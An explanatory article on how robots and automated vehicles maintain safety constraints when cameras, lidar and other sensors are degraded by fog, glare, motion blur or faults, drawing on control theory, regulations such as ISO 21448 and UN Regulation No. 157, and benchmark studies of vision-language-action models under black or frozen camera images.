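# How Robots and Automated Vehicles Keep Their Safety Constraints When Their Sensors Are Degraded

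## Why a safety constraint depends on perception

A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for as long as a robot or automated vehicle is running. For example, a robot arm must stay a minimum distance from the person beside it, and a car must keep enough clear road ahead to stop. Engineers write such a condition as h(x) ≥ 0, where x is the true state of the machine and its surroundings (positions, speeds, headings). The function h is positive when there is room to spare, zero at the limit and negative when the condition is broken. The states where h(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and a controller keeps the machine safe by choosing actions that keep x in that set.

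No machine has direct access to the true state x. Its software estimates x from camera images, lidar (laser) scans and readings from its own joints. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025), a paper on control with unfamiliar sensor data, writes this estimate as x̂ = x + e(x), where e(x) is the perception error. The controller can therefore compute h(x̂) but never h(x). Suppose an arm must keep one metre from a person, so that h is the distance minus one. The person stands 0.8 m away, but a blurred image yields an estimate of 1.2 m. The check returns +0.2 and passes, although the true value is −0.2, and nothing in the calculation reveals the difference. A passed check proves safety only if h(x̂) exceeds zero by more than the perception error could account for, which requires knowing how large that error can get.

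### Vision-language-action models

Many newer robots, and some driving systems, go from images to movement without first listing objects and their distances. They run a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, often with the robot's own state, and outputs robot actions or a driving trajectory. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each image into numerical features, a language model combines the features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands for the robot. The survey represents the full model as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), the probability of each action aₜ given the observations so far and the instruction l, without the true state x as an input.

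Some VLAs use images together with proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own body, such as joint angles and gripper position. Others use only images, so they have no other sensor data when the images degrade. Some VLAs produce a "chunk" of several future actions from a single observation, which makes movement smoother but means the robot acts for a while on outdated information.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) studies Alpamayo R1, a driving VLA with 10 billion parameters. The model takes the views of several cameras and the car's recent motion, and outputs 64 waypoints for the next 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation. The paper sketches how fog could make such a model fail. In its example, the car is following another vehicle when morning fog hides that vehicle from the camera. The explanation switches to "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear", and the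 trajectory follows the explanation. An outside monitor may detect nothing unusual, since the output is still a normal trajectory with a plausible reason.

### Three places for a constraint

Developers can put a safety constraint into the trained policy (the mapping from observations to actions), into a separate safety filter, or into a supervisor that triggers a fallback. Each of these depends on perception differently.

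In the policy, the constraint is usually only a learned tendency. Most VLAs are trained by behaviour cloning, which raises the probability of the actions human demonstrators took. If the demonstrators kept the gripper away from people, the model will tend to do so too, but no term in the basic training objective measures the distance to a person. Developers can add safety constraints to the training, and Li and colleagues list several methods, but the trained model still maps images to actions. The constraint therefore holds only if the hazard is visible in the images and resembles the hazards in the training data closely enough for the network to respond.

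A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it would violate a constraint. Many filters use a control barrier function h and limit how fast h may fall so that it never drops below zero. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that such a filter leaves safe actions nearly unchanged and corrects unsafe ones as little as possible. A developer can also add a filter without retraining anything. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives this as a reason to want filters, because they can enforce the rules of a particular deployment independently of the policy.

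The filter still needs x̂, which must include the shape, position and velocity of the obstacles. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a real robot can get these only through onboard perception. A robot arm has to touch some things and avoid others, so its filter must also distinguish, for example, a cup from the hand reaching for it. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filter acts only on the current state, has no model of the task, and depends on the underlying controller for progress. Even a filter that is independent of the policy may well use the same camera, so both can miss the same person in fog.

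Yun and Azizan tested how well a standard barrier-function filter works when perception gets worse. They simulated a four-legged robot with a head camera and a controller that steered it into an obstacle, so that only the filter could prevent a crash. A neural network estimated the obstacle's distance and direction from the camera image. In high-contrast scenes with a sphere, like those used to train the network, the robot collided in 2% of trials. When they reduced the contrast to imitate dense fog and replaced the sphere with a cube, it collided in 97%, even though the filter's equations had not changed.

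The shape changed along with the visibility, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of fog. The other simulation, of a small race car with lidar, had no fog. The car never hit the small round obstacles on which its network had trained, but it hit larger squares, triangles and stars in 18% of 1,000 runs. Unfamiliar geometry alone can therefore make a filter fail, though the failures were far less frequent than in the camera test.

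A supervisor instead judges whether the machine is still fit to continue. If it isn't, the supervisor slows the machine, calls on a person or brings the machine to a minimal risk condition, which for a car is a stable stop. To make this judgment, it needs a measure of how well perception is currently working, which a list of obstacles does not provide. It also needs that measure early. Yun and Azizan object to designs that switch to a fallback controller when they detect unfamiliar input, arguing that the reaction can come too late.

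### Sources of perception error

Part of the perception error comes from randomness in the measurement, such as electronic noise in a camera. Engineers can measure this aleatoric uncertainty in advance and allow for it. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned, is harder to allow for. It rises when the network receives out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike the data used to train or calibrate it. The true error can then be far larger than any in the calibration data, so an error bound that holds for familiar images may fail badly. More varied training data helps, but Yun and Azizan consider it untenable to capture every real-world scenario that way.

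Fog belongs to both categories, so the remedy depends on how dense it is. Dense fog scatters the light from a distant car until the image holds almost no trace of it, and no amount of training will let the network detect that car. In thinner fog the car is still visible, but the image may look unlike any the network was trained on, so training on foggy images could help.

Manufacturers limit their exposure by declaring an operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated driving systems, defines it as the operating conditions a manufacturer designs a system for, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for such systems, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*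 (2026) reports that they require driving at least as good as a competent human's. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft regulations called for manufacturers to include weather and lighting in their ODD descriptions.

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions a system is designed to operate in, and these may not match the conditions its training data covers. A manufacturer could include light fog in the ODD even though the training set has only a handful of foggy scenes. The car would then be allowed to drive in light fog, but its network would receive out-of-distribution input that it handles poorly. A rule that requires 100 m of visibility also works only if the car can measure visibility, which it must do with the sensors that the fog is degrading.

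### Hazards without a fault

A camera can produce poor images in fog even though its electronics work and its software runs as written, so a self-test may find no fault. The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, did not cover this case because it deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour. It assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses what happens when a component departs from it.

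ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), often called SOTIF, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, from insufficiencies in a system's specification or performance. Its examples include a function that cannot correctly perceive the environment and an algorithm that handles variations in sensor input poorly, and it notes that these factors are relevant to machine learning. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for the specific circumstance in a scenario that sets off the hazard. Even small details can matter, such as the optical properties of the windshield in front of a camera or vibration where a sensor is mounted.

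Under this division, ISO 26262 covers a dead camera, and ISO 21448 covers a working camera that fails to detect a pedestrian in fog. In EU law, the European Commission likewise distinguishes "functional safety" from "operational safety", which covers missed detections, fog, rain and sunlight in systems without faults. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so it does not cover a robot arm in a factory or kitchen. It is a framework of argument and guidance, and ISO currently lists it as due for revision.

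### A worked example: stopping within sight

A car's stopping distance is v·t + v²/(2a), where v·t is the distance it covers at speed v during the delay t before the brakes act, and v²/(2a) is the braking distance at deceleration a. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 15 m plus 75 m, or 90 m. The constraint is then h = D − 90 ≥ 0, where D is the length of road ahead, in metres, that the car can safely treat as clear.

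The value of h now depends on D. If the sensors reach 150 m on a clear day and detect nothing, D is 150 m. If fog cuts their reach to 50 m and they again detect nothing, D is 50 m, and the road beyond is unknown. The sensors output the same empty list of obstacles in both cases. Software that still assumes a reach of 150 m in the fog computes h = 60 and keeps its speed, when the correct value is −40. If a stationary truck then appears at 50 m, the car covers 15 m before braking, brakes over the remaining 35 m, and hits the truck at about 21.9 m/s, or 79 km/h.

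To stop within 50 m, the car must satisfy 0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 50, so its highest safe speed is about 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the limit falls to about 18.1 m/s.

Slow detection makes this much worse. If the car takes 2 s to detect the fog at 30 m/s, it travels 60 m in that time, which is already farther than its sensor range. It covers another 15 m during the half-second delay and 36 m while braking to 21.7 m/s. For all of those roughly 111 m, it is moving too fast to stop for an obstacle at the edge of its sensor range.

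A version of this calculation is already law in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation ties the top speed a manufacturer may declare to how far ahead the sensors reliably detect a target. Assuming braking at 5 m/s², it requires a detection range of at least 46 m for 60 km/h, rising to 150 m for 130 km/h. Interpolating in its table gives 106 m for 108 km/h. The formula above gives 105 m with the regulation's weaker braking and the same half-second delay.

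These are minimum figures for the sensors under good conditions. In operation, the United Nations text requires the system to adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range. The system must also detect and compensate for conditions that shorten that range, for instance by slowing down or returning control to the driver. Under the same text, a single perception malfunction "without failure" should not cause a hazardous event. The manufacturer decides how the car detects that its range has shrunk, and must describe the strategy for assessment.

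Fog affects braking through a chain of sensor, estimate, constraint, detection and response. In the example, the sensor loses 100 m of range but the estimate of clear road does not change, so the constraint check passes on a false number. The vehicle travels 60 m before it detects the loss of range, and must then respond within the road that remains.

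## What fog, glare, motion blur and faults do to sensor data

In real fog, objects fade gradually with distance, at a rate that depends on the sensor. The stopping example simplified this by assuming the car could detect everything within 50 m and nothing beyond.

### Fog

Fog changes a camera image in two ways. Droplets scatter away part of the light coming from an object, and they also scatter daylight into the lens from the air in between. The standard model combines both effects:

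I = J·e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, J is the brightness it would record in clear air, d is the distance to the object and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The extinction coefficient β (in m⁻¹) is larger in denser fog. Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = (J − A)·e^(−βd), so an object's contrast against the fog shrinks exponentially with distance.

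Visibility is the distance at which only a small fraction of that contrast remains. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of car sensor faults, sets that fraction at 2%, which makes the visibility equal to 3.912/β. A visibility of 100 m then means β ≈ 0.039 per metre, and an object at 50 m keeps about 14% of its contrast. Suppose a dark car would differ from the fog behind it by 100 brightness levels, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with no fog in between. It differs by 14 levels at 50 m and by 2 levels at 100 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj model typical camera noise as random variation with a standard deviation of 10 levels, enough to hide a difference of 2 in any single pixel. Boosting the contrast amplifies the noise by the same factor.

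The 2% threshold is only a convention. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a simulated driving dataset, uses 5%, so its "100 m" fog has a β of only 0.030. In that fog, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast, and visibility under the 2% rule would be 130 m. An operational design domain that requires at least 100 m of visibility is therefore ambiguous unless it also specifies the threshold.

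Lidar's laser light crosses the fog twice, to the object and back, so fog multiplies its signal by e^(−2βd). If laser light fades at the same rate as daylight, the echo from an object at 50 m has 2% of its clear-air strength. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some of the laser light. When that reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar records a point in mid-air instead of the object. *FogDrive* reproduces both effects. According to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), the resulting scan keeps most nearby structure but loses echoes and gains phantom points in distant areas. Fog can therefore make a car miss a real obstacle or brake when there is none.

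Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, so it passes almost undisturbed through fog droplets, which measure roughly 1 to 40 micrometres. Panwar and colleagues therefore leave their radar data unchanged in fog. This is physically reasonable, but it means their dataset assumes radar's advantage and cannot test it. Thermal cameras fall somewhere in between. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes them as unaffected by fog or smoke, though unable to show colour or fine detail. That is probably too strong for fog, because many thermal cameras work at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, within the range of droplet sizes.

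Panwar and colleagues tested a camera-based vehicle detector on the same simulated scenes with different amounts of fog, scoring it by mean average precision, where 1 is perfect. A detector trained on clear images scored 0.692 in clear air, 0.561 at 165 m of visibility, 0.459 at 100 m and 0.272 at 50 m. A detector trained on foggy images scored 0.647 at 50 m. The foggy images evidently still contained much of the information needed for detection, but the detector trained on clear images could not use it. Detectors may do worse in real fog, since the fog formula adds no camera noise.

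### Glare

Above a certain brightness, a camera pixel saturates and records the same value however bright the light is. A low sun and the white van in front of it can therefore merge into one white patch that no later processing can separate. Some of the light also bounces between lens surfaces and lands elsewhere in the image as streaks, spots or a pale veil. This lens flare lowers contrast much as fog does, but it affects near objects as well as distant ones.

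When exposure control protects the bright parts of an image, it makes the dark parts darker. If the camera cuts its exposure to a sixteenth, the pixel value of a pedestrian in shadow drops from 80 to 5, assuming pixel values are proportional to light. The adjustment can also take several frames, so a car leaving a tunnel may briefly receive nearly white images. The opposite problem is black clipping, where too little light reaches the pixels to register. In *E-VLA*, Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied black clipping using a camera on a robot's wrist.

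Radar does not respond to visible light, so light that blinds a camera does not affect radar's distance measurements. Lidar works in darkness, but sunlight adds background noise because it contains the near-infrared wavelengths lidar uses. The lidar dataset *LIBRE* (2020) includes tests with a 6 kW xenon lamp as an artificial sun. An event camera's pixels each report changes in brightness instead of recording whole frames, which lets the camera work across a much wider range of brightness. As Zhai and colleagues dimmed the light, the ordinary image signal decayed quickly while the event camera kept producing about 87,000 events per second. That result does not show how the event camera performs facing the sun.

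Tests of perception software often simplify glare. Priyadershi and Frtunikj simulate it by multiplying the brightness of every camera image by 1.6, which saturates any pixel above 159 but produces no flare. The method also brightens all the cameras' images equally, whereas a real low sun would blind only the cameras facing it.

### Motion blur

While a camera's shutter is open, the image of an object moving relative to the camera slides across the pixels. Its speed in pixels per second is f·v/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels, v is the relative sideways speed and Z is the distance. If a wrist camera with a 600-pixel focal length moves sideways at 0.5 m/s, 0.3 m from a cup, the cup's image moves at 600 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1,000 pixels per second, so a 20 ms exposure smears it over 20 pixels. The camera moves 10 mm in that time, so each edge of the cup is blurred over 10 mm whatever the lens,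 which is a lot for a gripper with a few millimetres of clearance. Rotation adds blur that hardly depends on distance. Turning the camera at one radian per second smears the centre of the image by 12 pixels in the same exposure.

Darkness makes blur worse because the camera needs a longer exposure. At the 10 ms exposure that Zhai and colleagues use by default, the smear in this example would be 10 pixels, and at 100 ms it would be 100. A longer exposure also delays the image.

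On a car, motion blur mostly affects the view to the side. With *FogDrive*'s 537-pixel focal length and a 10 ms exposure, a post 10 m to the side of a car moving at 30 m/s blurs by about 16 pixels. A pedestrian 50 m ahead and 2 m to the side of the camera's path blurs by about a tenth of a pixel. The road ahead stays sharp unless the car turns or hits a bump.

Lidar and scanning radar have a related problem because they measure different directions at different moments. The lidar used for *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024), a dataset recorded on Swiss roads, completes ten scans a second, so a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m during one scan. Software can correct for the movement of the car carrying the sensor, but other moving vehicles still appear distorted.

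Event cameras have no exposure period, so they largely avoid motion blur, but the number of events they record depends on how fast the scene moves. Zhai and colleagues note that collecting events over a fixed time can yield too little data when the arm moves slowly and a blurred picture when it moves fast.

### Sensors compared in real weather

*MUSES* compares sensors using real-world data. Brödermann and colleagues trained similar neural networks on different sensor combinations and tested how well each network identified the objects and surfaces in a scene. The scores measure panoptic quality, where 100 is perfect.

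| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Camera + event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Camera + radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 44.8 |
| Camera + lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 49.7 |

Lidar was the most useful single addition in every condition, but in fog its lead over radar shrank to 0.4 points. This is consistent with the lidar data, in which 43.4% of the labelled objects in fog had fewer than ten returns and 22.3% had none.

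Fog lowered the camera-only network's score by just 2.3 points, far less than in the *FogDrive* test. However, the *MUSES* networks had trained on foggy scenes, and annotators could leave regions unlabelled if they could not identify them. Objects completely hidden by fog may therefore not have counted towards the score. The table is better evidence of which sensors help than of how dangerous fog is.

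Other results on lidar seem to conflict. *RAF* (2026) reports that adding lidar to a camera–radar detector raised its score in adverse weather from 41.5 to 66.4. In the simulations of *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a lidar–camera system fell to 32.97 in fog, while a radar–camera system reached 65.12 in sparse fog. The lidar–camera system did better than the radar–camera system in rain, so the type of weather probably explains much of the difference. A designer who picks sensors by their average score in "adverse weather" could easily choose the wrong set for fog.

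### Faults

Possenti and colleagues sort faults by whether they come from hardware, the environment, calibration, software, or an interaction between several of these. But a controller receives only the resulting data, and the same symptom can have many causes.

| Fault | What reaches the software | Does the data look valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | No image, or a black one | No |
| Frozen frame | The last good image, repeatedly | Yes |
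| Delay | Good images, each too late | Yes |
| Dropped data | Gaps between frames, or part of a frame | Sometimes |
| Dirt, water or a crack on the lens | A current image with a hidden or distorted region | Mostly |
| Lost calibration | A sharp, current image with the wrong camera position or angle | Yes |

Some of these errors are easy to estimate. The fault-injection toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released can delay camera images by up to eight frames, or 0.8 s at ten frames per second. A car at 30 m/s covers 24 m in that time. If a camera has turned by one degree on its mount, software that assumes the old angle will misplace an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m, which could make a parked car appear to be in the wrong lane.

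Dirt on a lens is harder to look around than an object in the scene. When a box hides a cup, a robot can move its camera to see around the box. But a drop on the lens moves with the camera, as Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*. Moving the camera may uncover the cup, but the drop will then hide something else.

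A frozen image is often more dangerous than a missing one, because software can detect a missing image and start a fallback. A frozen image has the right format, normal brightness and familiar content, so a check for out-of-distribution input finds nothing unusual. The software then checks the safety constraint using people's positions from when the image froze. Checking timestamps can expose the problem, unless a faulty driver puts a new timestamp on the old frame. The same driver fault can also affect sensors differently. In the toolkit, a "silent failure" repeats the last good camera frame but produces an empty lidar or radar frame, which software that doesn't check for empty frames could interpret as an empty road.

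Later stages of processing can also hide a failure. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) tested three programs that reconstruct a camera's path from its images, using corrupted driving video. The older program, ORB-SLAM2, returned a usable path in only 37 of 63 attempts with simple image corruptions. The two neural programs, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, returned a path every time, but their error often exceeded 100 m under corruptions that accounted for scene depth. Their median errors on clean video were already 65 m and 82 m, so corruption did not cause all of the error. A wrong path could have reached the planner without triggering the fallback that a missing path could have triggered.

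### Failures that strike several sensors

Extra sensors protect a machine best when they fail independently. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian 1% of the time. If the misses are independent, both miss in 0.01% of cases. If every miss happens in dense fog that makes both sensors fail at once, both miss in 1% of cases, a hundred times as often.

Weather easily creates such a link. *RadarOcc* (2024) shows scenes in which rain or snow covers the camera lens and scatters the lidar beams, so objects ahead disappear from both sensors, though radar still detected them. Mounting can create a link too. In *MUSES*, the normal camera and the event camera sat behind the same acrylic window, where one splash could obscure both. Sensors can also disturb each other directly. *M2P2* (2024), a dataset for driving off-road in the dark, had to use an infrared filter on its event camera because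 lidar pulses would otherwise register as false events.

Possenti and colleagues argue that software and calibration faults are especially troublesome for systems that merge several sensors. A late or misaligned stream conflicts with the others, yet each sensor seems to work properly on its own, and giving more weight to the clearer image doesn't correct its position. *RAF* found that merging in camera data sometimes lowered detection scores in bad weather, apparently because the obscured images acted as noise.

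### What synthetic corruptions leave out

Much of the evidence on degraded perception comes from clean recordings that researchers corrupt with software. They can then compare the same scene with and without the corruption, which real weather rarely allows, but the software omits some effects of real conditions.

A test's result can depend on whether the degradation it applies changes from frame to frame. If the test adds fresh random noise to every frame, averaging 16 frames of a still scene cuts the noise to a quarter, so software that combines frames looks robust. Averaging does not remove a smear of mud, because the mud stays in the same place in every frame. Possenti and colleagues therefore keep cracks and deposits fixed across frames, but they have not calibrated their severity levels against real damaged sensors.

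Water drops are hard to imitate because real ones bend light, run and merge. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues approximate them with blurred, semi-transparent circles. Real recordings can also understate the problem, because the *MUSES* team coated the window and lidar cover with water repellent and wiped them regularly. Rain in the air is also hard to imitate. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) attributes most of the visibility loss to mist and sheets of water, which do not depend on rainfall rate alone.

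Simple blur filters also omit the distortion from rolling shutter, where a camera reads an image row by row. In the wrist-camera example, a 20 ms readout would shift the bottom of the image 20 pixels relative to the top, so a vertical edge would appear slanted. A controller could then misjudge an object's angle even if every row were sharp.

Whether these omissions matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, and found that their average scores on synthetic corruptions correlated strongly with their scores in real bad conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) looked at individual corruptions and found a strong correlation for snow but only a weak one for fog and brightness. Synthetic fog can therefore be a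 poor guide to performance in real fog even when the average scores correlate strongly.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether synthetic corruptions can at least show which of two programs, DPVO or DROID-SLAM, performs better. DPVO did better in 30 of 43 comparisons that used simple image changes, while DROID-SLAM did better in all 33 that used corruptions based on scene depth. On real recordings of a rainy drive and a winter drive, the better program was the same as in the matching synthetic tests, but on an evening drive the result was reversed. The synthetic evening test changed brightness and contrast but did not reproduce headlights, automatic exposure or blur from long exposures. The study had only one real drive per condition, each on a different route, so it shows that synthetic tests can be wrong about which program is better, but not how often.

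Adding synthetic fog also doesn't change how road users behave. Panwar and colleagues use the same traffic in clear air and in fog, and they include no pedestrians, motorcycles or bicycles. In real fog, drivers may slow down, switch on fog lamps or follow the tail lights ahead too closely. A planner that copes with blurred images of normal traffic may still fail when the car in front brakes suddenly for something the fog had hidden.

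## What robot arms do when their cameras fail

A robot arm that fails at a task may have stopped harmlessly above the table or pushed its gripper into a shelf. Most benchmarks for vision-language-action models (VLAs) score both as failures, so they can measure how often degraded images ruin a task but not how dangerous the arm became.

Many of these scores come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which an arm moves household objects around a table. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the benchmark's scenes in seven ways and tested ten VLAs. Jitter and blur in the images cut the success rate of OpenVLA, an early open model, from 76.5% to 19.3%, and its successor OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 76.7%. Moving the scene camera, which views the table from outside, instead cut the rates to 1.1% and 59.7%.

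OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without that camera succeeded in only 51.4% of the noisy episodes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera but left the wrist camera working, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. When they blacked out both cameras, success fell to almost zero.

When OpenVLA-OFT faced two changes at once, it consistently did worse than it would have if their effects were independent. Suppose noise alone leaves a model with 80% of its normal successes and a moved camera alone leaves it with 60%. If the effects were independent, about 48% would remain with both. Testing one degradation at a time can therefore overestimate how well a model will perform when several occur together.

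Newer models handle sensor noise better than they handle a moved camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 90.2% of episodes with sensor noise and 65.7% with new camera viewpoints. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, but only 60.9% with moved cameras. None of these figures account for collisions during the task.

### Unsafe successes with working cameras

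*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) measured how often policies with working cameras break safety limits. Its limits include 200 N of contact force, 5 mm of movement for objects the robot should leave alone, and 15° of tilt for an object it is carrying. Software calculates a signed margin for each limit, like h(x) ≥ 0, from the simulator's true state. Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of LIBERO episodes but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of episodes. In RoboCasa-365, a harder set of simulated kitchen tasks, each policy broke a limit in 38–56% of its successful episodes.

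Fan and colleagues score the severity of violations as well as counting them, because a count alone doesn't distinguish a 201 N contact from a 500 N impact. Severity runs from 0 at the limit to 1 at a fixed "severe" level, which is 400 N for contact force, so the 201 N contact scores 0.005 and the 500 N impact scores 1.

In the kitchen tasks, policies that succeeded more often were not safer. Among five policies tested on the same episodes, success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, while the share of safe episodes stayed between 48.9% and 52.0%. Some safety violations may come from the task or the limit rather than the policy. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every policy broke a limit each time it succeeded, so the task may be nearly impossible without contact that the limits forbid.

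Failed episodes broke a limit more often than successful ones (58% versus 22%), so a camera fault that causes more failures might also cause more violations. The size of the increase depends heavily on the type of fault.

### Black images and frozen images

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two camera faults in two current VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. One camera's image either goes black or freezes while the other camera works normally.

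The team also trained separate versions of each model with and without proprioception, which here means the position and orientation of the gripper and the positions of its two fingers. The success rates below pool 450 episodes per condition from three LIBERO suites (Spatial, Object and Goal), with the fault present from the start.

| Model | Proprioception | No fault | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
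|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 93.1% | 28.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% | 3.6% |
| π0.5 | No | 94.4% | 9.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | Yes | 98.7% | 51.6% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| GR00T | No | 97.1% | 34.4% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The arm's success rate is almost equally low with a black wrist image and a frozen one. To find out what the arm did in each case, Suh and colleagues measured physical outcomes on the Spatial suite only, with 150 episodes per condition. The next table gives their results for π0.5 with proprioception, again with the fault present from the start. "Other object moved" means that an object the robot should have left alone was more than 2 cm out of place for at least six consecutive samples. "High force" means a contact force above 100 N, roughly the weight of 10 kg, for at least five consecutive samples at 20 per second.

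| Camera input | Success | Other object moved | High force | Joint over speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

With a black wrist image, the arm usually failed but never applied sustained high force. With a frozen image, it applied sustained high force in more than a third of episodes and moved other objects eight times as often as with a black one. It also touched things it should not for 19.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% with a black image. With GR00T, at least one joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit in 82.0% of episodes when the wrist image was frozen and 3.3% when it was black.

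In the first 105 steps (about five seconds), π0.5 moved other objects in 2.0% of episodes with a black wrist image and 23.3% with a frozen one, so the contrast isn't explained by failed episodes running longer and leaving more time for accidents. The force figures are less certain because the team did not record which contact produced the highest force. The arm may sometimes have been pressing on the table or on itself.

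A likely cause is that a frozen image doesn't show how far the arm has moved. If the image shows a bowl 10 cm to the right of the gripper, the model may keep moving the gripper right after it has passed the bowl. The recorded commands fit this explanation. Suh and colleagues compared the direction of each movement command with the direction in a normal run, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. With a frozen wrist image, π0.5 scored 1.00 in the first second. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds it scored −0.10, compared with 0.74 when the wrist image was blacked out. A monitor that checks only the commands would have detected almost nothing wrong in the first second of the freeze.

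### Faults that begin after grasping

Which fault is worse depends on when it begins. In a separate set of Spatial episodes, the fault began shortly after the gripper had closed. With proprioception, π0.5 succeeded in 77.3% of episodes with a black wrist image and 69.3% with a frozen one. High force occurred in 0% of episodes with the black image and 2.0% with the frozen one. An old image may have done less harm here because an object in the gripper looks much the same to the wrist camera throughout the move. A frozen scene image was still dangerous, with success in 6.7% of episodes and a joint exceeding its speed limit in 41.3%.

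Suh and colleagues count an object as dropped when the robot's fingers lose contact with it and it then falls more than 5 cm within a tenth of a second.

| Model | Proprioception | No fault | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 1.3% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | No | 1.3% | 28.7% | 6.7% |
| GR00T | Yes | 2.0% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| GR00T | No | 0.7% | 42.7% | 6.7% |

Without proprioception, a black wrist image led to clearly more dropped objects than a frozen one, probably because the model could neither see the object nor sense the position of its fingers. Blackout also made the policies switch between opening and closing the gripper more often. With proprioception, the differences between black and frozen wrist images were small enough to be due to chance. When the scene camera failed instead, both models with proprioception dropped slightly more objects when the image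 froze than when it went black.

A robot that replaced every suspect image with a black one would therefore avoid some violent movements but might drop what it was carrying. Dropping a pan of hot oil would be much more serious than dropping a plastic bowl.

### What the remaining sensors can replace

The working camera was a poor backup for the failed one. To find out why, Suh and colleagues removed selected things from one camera's view while leaving them physically in place. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, π0.5 succeeded in 2.7% of episodes and GR00T in none, even though the scene camera still showed every object. Adding proprioception (joint and finger positions) changed neither figure, because those positions don't show where a bowl is.

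Proprioception did help when the missing information was about the robot itself. With the arm and the gripper's palm hidden from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of episodes without proprioception and 63.3% with it. The share of episodes in which a joint came close to its limit fell from 42.7% to 8.0%.

Another test showed how little π0.5 uses the scene camera at close range. The team gave the model conflicting images from its two cameras, with the target shifted 3 cm in only one. When the gripper was within 6 cm of the target, shifting the target in the wrist image alone typically changed the movement command 87% as much as shifting it in both images, while shifting it in the scene image alone changed the command only 3% as much. Two cameras are redundant only if the model can switch between them, which these models had mostly not learned to do.

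When the wrist image was frozen from the start, π0.5 broke joint speed limits less often with proprioception than without it, but moved other objects more often (42.7% of episodes versus 37.3%).

### Trials on real arms

The team repeated part of the experiment on a small real arm, a WidowX, using π0.5 to put a block in a bowl. With proprioception, the arm succeeded in all ten trials without a fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with a black or frozen wrist image. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something other than the block. Without proprioception, it failed every trial with a black or frozen scene image.

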